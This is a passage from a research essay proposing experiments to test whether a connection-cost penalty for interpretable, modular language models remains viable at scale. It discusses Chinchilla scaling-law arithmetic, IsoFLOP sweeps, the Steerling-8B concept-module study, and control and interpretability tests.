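More than one explanation can be true. For example, a penalty could both slow training and produce useless modules. If the experiment finds none of the other obstacles, only the fifth explanation remains.

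The tests of the architecture need controls, because exempting any part of a model from the penalty reduces the harm, whatever its cause. If the gap closes when only the MLPs are penalized, the researcher should also exempt a random third of the weights, the same share that attention holds, and attribute the harm to attention only if the random exemption helps less.

Even when only the MLPs are penalized, all the layers share one ordering of the residual stream's channels. To test whether this causes the gap, a researcher could keep three quarters of the channels in their positions and put the rest in a common pool that any neuron can reach at the minimum connection length. Layers could then combine distant channels through the pool. As a control, the researcher could instead apply the minimum penalty to a random quarter of the connections. If the pool closes the gap and the control doesn't,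 the problem was that different layers need different orderings.

### What a loss gap is worth

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

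The formula can convert a loss gap into a number of weights. TopoLM, the topographic model by Rathi and colleagues, had a loss 0.109 nats higher than its ordinary counterpart. A model of that shape has about 129 million weights. DeepMind's original constants, A = 406.4 and α = 0.3392, give a size term of

406.4 / (129 million)^0.3392 = 0.721

Adding the gap raises this to 0.830, the size term of an ordinary model with about 85 million weights. By this measure, the spatial loss harmed the model as much as removing a third of its weights would.

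Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them poorly. This was mainly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and its paper had rounded the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' values, A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, give 86 million weights instead of 85 million.

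The close agreement makes the conversion look more precise than it is. Both sets of constants describe the same Chinchilla models, which were trained on different text from TopoLM and used a different tokenizer. The standard error of the newer A is about a quarter of its value. The formula also assumes that every training token is new, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that it fits poorly when training repeats the same text. TopoLM's training may have repeated text, because Rathi and colleagues continued it until the validation loss had risen three times in a row. "A third" is therefore only a rough guide to how serious such a gap is, and it comes from a penalty on dissimilar neighbors, not on long connections.

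### A fixed offset or a worse exponent

If a connection-cost penalty also produced a gap of 0.109 nats in a model with 129 million weights, the gap in larger models would depend on which constants in the formula the penalty had changed. The table shows three possibilities, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants as the baseline and assuming that the penalty doesn't affect the data term. In the second row, A also has to fall, because the lower exponent alone would produce a gap of about 1.05 nats at 129 million weights.

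| What the penalty changes | Gap at 129 million weights | Gap at 1 billion | Gap at 7 billion | Effective size at 129 million | Effective size at 1 billion | Effective size at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises by 15% (fixed offset) | 0.109 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| α falls from 0.348 to 0.30, and A from 482 to 227 (worse exponent) | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.071 | 67% | 51% | 39% |
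| E rises by 0.109 (higher floor) | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 67% | 46% | 26% |

With a fixed offset, the penalized model always predicts as well as an ordinary model with two thirds as many weights. A developer could compensate at any size by making the model 50% larger, which would take about 1.5 times the compute, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that OpenAI estimated for its weight-sparse transformers.

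If the penalty worsens the exponent, the handicap grows with model size. A penalized model with 7 billion weights would predict only as well as an ordinary one with 2.7 billion, and larger models would waste a greater share of their weights. But the gap in nats shrinks in this case too, so a researcher who saw it fall from 0.109 to 0.071 might conclude that the penalty was becoming harmless, even though the share of wasted weights had almost doubled.

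The superposition explanation is compatible with either pattern. If a model always has 16 modules and each one still uses strong superposition, every module has a sixteenth of the width at any scale, so the result is roughly a fixed offset. But a penalty that shrinks weights enough to push the model into weak superposition would probably worsen the exponent. In Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^a, the loss under weak superposition falls roughly as 1/m^(a − 1), where m is the width. With a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%, compared with about half under strong superposition. Only the weak-superposition version predicts a disadvantage that grows with scale, which would explain why a penalty works in small networks and fails in large ones.

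There is some reason to expect a fixed offset. The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that very general properties of language models fix the exponents, while details of the architecture and data change only the coefficients. Its formula divides the size term into a part for width and a part for depth:

loss from limited size = c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and c_m and c_ℓ are coefficients. For a given number of weights, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m / 2c_ℓ, or about 64 for the Chinchilla models. This ratio offers another test of the superposition explanation. If modules crowd features together, the penalty should raise c_m but not c_ℓ, so penalized models should work best when they are wider and shallower than ordinary ones. The researcher would have to compare extreme shapes, because any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss (the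 part above E) by less than 5%.

Some changes to architecture affect the scaling exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But replacing several modern components of the transformer with older versions left the exponent almost unchanged. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7.4-billion-weight model with a growing architecture matched the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 on a group of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. The architecture's advantage increased with scale.

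Research on layers with restricted connections is closer to the question. *Building on Efficient Foundations* (2024) kept 63% or 32% of the weights in the MLPs of language models, in fixed patterns. The gap between the restricted and ordinary models was smaller at larger sizes, but only the ordinary models were trained on the optimal amount of text for their size, which could have exaggerated the trend. *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (2024) used the optimal amount for every design and found that the best patterns scaled about as well as ordinary matrices. Restricting connections therefore doesn't have to worsen the scaling exponent, but these patterns spread information across the layer much more freely than isolated modules would.

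### How an IsoFLOP sweep works

An IsoFLOP sweep measures the offset and the exponent by training models of several sizes with the same amount of compute. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic.) Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, so a larger model has to learn from less text. With a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a model with 204 million weights can train on 16.3 billion tokens, one with 408 million on 8.2 billion, and one with 816 million on 4.1 billion.

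At a fixed compute budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few weights and the largest are trained on too little text. The bottom of the curve gives the best model size and the lowest loss for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets gives a line showing how the lowest loss falls as compute grows.

A researcher would draw this line once for ordinary models and once for penalized ones, then measure how many times as much compute the penalized models need to reach the same loss. A constant multiple indicates a fixed offset, and one that rises with the budget indicates a worse exponent. Plotting the losses against GPU hours as well as operations would test the second explanation. If the penalized models lag only in the plot against GPU hours, the method needs better engineering.

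The usual way to find the bottom of each U is to fit a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gives the wrong answer even on noiseless data, because the true curve is lopsided whenever α and β differ. With exponents like Chinchilla's, the estimate of the best model size is off by 4.1% when the models range from a sixteenth of that size to 16 times it, and by 0.3% when they range from half to double. A penalty that changed α would also change how lopsided the curve was, so the ordinary and penalized estimates could be wrong by different amounts. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole loss formula to all the runs at once instead.

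Extrapolations from that method can be unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for different constants that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute a given loss would require. Two fits can predict almost the same losses within the range of the data and different losses beyond it if one has a slightly higher E and a slightly larger α. A sweep of small models therefore can't settle the matter alone. The researcher should use it to predict the gap in a larger pair of models, then train that pair to test the prediction.

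### What Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B

The start-up Guide Labs has run a study of this kind for a different interpretability method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a "concept module" between the last layer of a transformer and the matrix that scores possible tokens. The module divides the final vector into 33,732 labeled concepts (such as academic and commercial publishing), about 101,000 unlabeled concepts that it learns on its own, and a remainder. Every token's score is an exact sum of contributions from these parts.

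Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models. Two predicted the next token, one with the concept module and one without. The other two were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, again with and without the module. They trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The budgets used to fit the scaling laws range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute.

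They conclude that the module imposes a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. They also extrapolated from the small models to Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, trained with about 250 times the largest compute budget used for the small models. They predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72, a difference of 0.11. A straight-line fit on a logarithmic graph, which ignores E, would have missed by 0.47.

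An error of 0.11 nats is good for such a long extrapolation, but it is as large as TopoLM's whole gap, so we can't tell whether the module reduced Steerling-8B's effective size by a large share or not at all. To measure the reduction, Guide Labs would have needed an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained the same way. Instead, it compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and found that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs.

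The fitted constants don't show a simple offset either. In the next-token models, the module changed the exponent for loss against compute from −0.060 to −0.070, so the constrained models seemed to improve faster with compute. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, in which the module makes up most of the weights and holds back performance. The module also appeared to lower E, the best achievable loss, from 1.857 to 1.193 nats, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. A constraint seems unlikely to lower E that much. A more likely cause is the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe, in which a change in E compensates for a change in the exponents.

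Even a clean offset in Guide Labs' models would be weak evidence about locality. The concept module comes after the last layer, so the attention and MLP matrices can be as tangled as in any other model. The module's share of the weights also shrinks as the models grow, from about 89% in the smallest to 4% in Steerling-8B, whereas a connection cost would apply to nearly every matrix at every size. The remainder carries whatever the concepts miss, and removing it made predictions so much worse that Guide Labs kept it. Guide Labs also has an interest in showing that interpretable models can compete, since it makes one.

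The study is still a good template, partly because it had problems late in training that didn't appear in its small trials. In a trial with 1 billion weights, a schedule that hid more and more tokens as training went on looked slightly better than the alternative. In the full run, the schedule coincided with a decline on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the model lost about a quarter of its peak score. The labeled and unlabeled concepts also began to overlap. A locality penalty could cause similar late problems, which is another reason to include a larger pair of models.

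### The design

The plan below is a proposal, not a published protocol. The sweep uses five model sizes at each compute budget, ranging from half to double the expected best size. The budgets range from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

| Stage | Models | Runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 124 million weights, with several penalty strengths and layout widths | 20 | When modules appear |
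| Sweep | 102 million to 3.3 billion weights, with and without the penalty, plus two extra pairs at each middle size | 56 | Offset, exponent and training time |
| Strength check | The four middle sizes, with two more values of λ | 8 | Whether λ suits larger models |
| Controls | 204 million and 816 million weights, with three alternatives to the penalty and three seeds each | 18 | Whether distance matters |
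| Architecture tests | 816 million weights, with MLPs only, a common pool and the two random exemptions, three seeds each | 12 | Whether attention or the shared ordering causes the gap |
| Final pair | 7 billion weights, with and without the penalty | 2 | Whether the prediction from small models holds |

This comes to about 14,200 GPU-hours, 45% more than the budget under the fifth explanation. None of the runs should repeat training text, because repetition would invalidate the loss formula.

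A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, including its starting weights and the order of its texts. Each penalized model should share a seed with an ordinary model, so that differences due to luck mostly cancel. Xu and colleagues used this pairing to test a training method that hides some input tokens, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights. The method lowered the loss for every seed at every size, even though the average improvement in the smallest model was only 0.006 nats. The difference between a fixed offset and a worse exponent in the table above is about 0.04 nats at 7 billion weights, so a careful experiment should be able to detect it.

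#### Carrying the penalty to larger models

If λ is too strong in the large models, the gap will appear to grow even if nothing is wrong with the method. It is unsettled how to adjust the strength even for ordinary weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) examined the common practice of tuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on a narrow model and reusing it in a wider one. In a model with 1 billion weights, this worked well only if the decay removed a fixed fraction of each weight per step, regardless of the learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that larger models also train for more steps, so the decay adds up. Reducing it with the square of the width seemed to help, but the paper cautions that this choice has no basis in a basic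 principle.

A connection cost subtracts a fixed amount from a weight rather than a fraction of it, so neither rule applies directly. A reasonable first guess is to shrink λ as fast as the sum of the absolute weights in a matrix grows. Under common starting weights, that sum grows with the width to the power 1.5, so λ would be about 12 times smaller at a width of 4,096 than at 768. The layout should also keep the same physical width, or every connection would get longer as the model grew.

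The extra runs at each middle size can then correct this guess by matching models on the wiring cost they reach instead of on their settings. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* compares a network's wiring cost with the lowest and highest costs possible after rewiring the same network. A position on this scale, such as a quarter of the way from lowest to highest, means roughly the same thing in small and large models. It also doesn't change when training shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so a model can't improve its score through the normalization loophole. The researcher could choose λ at each size to reach the same position, then compare the loss gaps.

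#### Separating distance from sparsity

Three controls show whether any benefit comes from locality. The first is plain L1 regularization, strong enough to leave the same share of weights near zero as the locality penalty does. If it produces equally useful modules, the layout adds nothing.

The second control keeps the distances but destroys the geometry. Before training, the researcher randomly shuffles the connection lengths within each weight matrix. The penalty still penalizes some connections more than others, in the same proportions. But in a real layout, two neurons close to a third are also fairly close to each other, so a whole group can have lightly penalized connections. Shuffling removes this property. Moving the neurons to random positions would not work as a control, because the new layout would be as orderly as the old one. In the small networks of *Space as Time Through Neuron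 Position Learning*, modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty only when the penalty included distance. In the other networks, it peaked at a weaker setting.

The third control divides each layer into fixed, isolated blocks from the start. It tests whether training needs to find the modules or whether arbitrary ones would do. These models need their own learning rates. *Compute Better Spent* (2024) found that layers with structured patterns, including blocks, often do much worse than ordinary layers at the ordinary layers' learning rates, so reusing those rates would make the penalty look better than it is.

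#### Measuring understanding

The simplest measure of interpretability is circuit size. Gao and colleagues compared circuits in sparse and dense models with the same loss on the training data. A test of locality should also match loss, since a penalized model might otherwise have smaller circuits only because it had learned less. In practice, this means comparing the penalized model with a smaller ordinary model that predicts equally well.

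Removing a module should damage some abilities much more than others. The experiment should compare this effect with that of removing both random groups of neurons and the specialized groups that Han and colleagues found in ordinary models. A penalty is worth using only if its modules are more specialized than the groups they found.

The most demanding test is whether someone who has studied a module can predict what it does. One person, or a language model, would read texts on which the module has a strong effect and write a short description. A second would see only the description and pairs of new texts, and guess which text in each pair the model would predict worse with the module switched off. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges shouldn't know whether a module came from the penalty or from one of the controls. Madsen and colleagues similarly tested their concept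 labels by mixing labels written by people and by a language model with deliberately misleading ones, without telling the raters which was which.

### Results for and against the penalty

The penalty would survive scaling if it produced modules at a strength that kept the effective size roughly constant from 100 million to 7 billion weights. The final pair matters most because it doesn't depend on extrapolation. If the effective size were 67% in the sweep, a gap near 0.03 nats at 7 billion weights would support a fixed offset, while a gap near 0.07 would point to a worse exponent. The modules would also have to outperform those from L1 and the shuffled distances, especially in the prediction test.

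A steady fall in effective size would count strongly against the penalty, as would modules that appeared only after predictions had become much worse. Superposition would be the likely cause if the penalty harmed wider models less at the same number of weights and the architecture tests made no difference. A worse exponent alone would not prove that superposition was the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests testing this more directly by checking whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes with width or data.

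Some results would support only part of the idea. If the shuffled distances produced equally good modules, a penalty on connections would still have support, but locality would have contributed nothing. If the circuits became smaller but the modules' behavior were no easier to predict, the penalty might still save investigators time, but it would not give them the readable parts that made it attractive.

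If no strength of the penalty produced better modules than L1 at 204 million and 816 million weights, the researcher would have little reason to train the 7-billion-weight pair. Larger models might still benefit, since Han and colleagues found separate reasoning areas only in models much more capable than GPT-2. But anyone proposing a larger test would need a specific reason to expect modules that the smaller models lacked.
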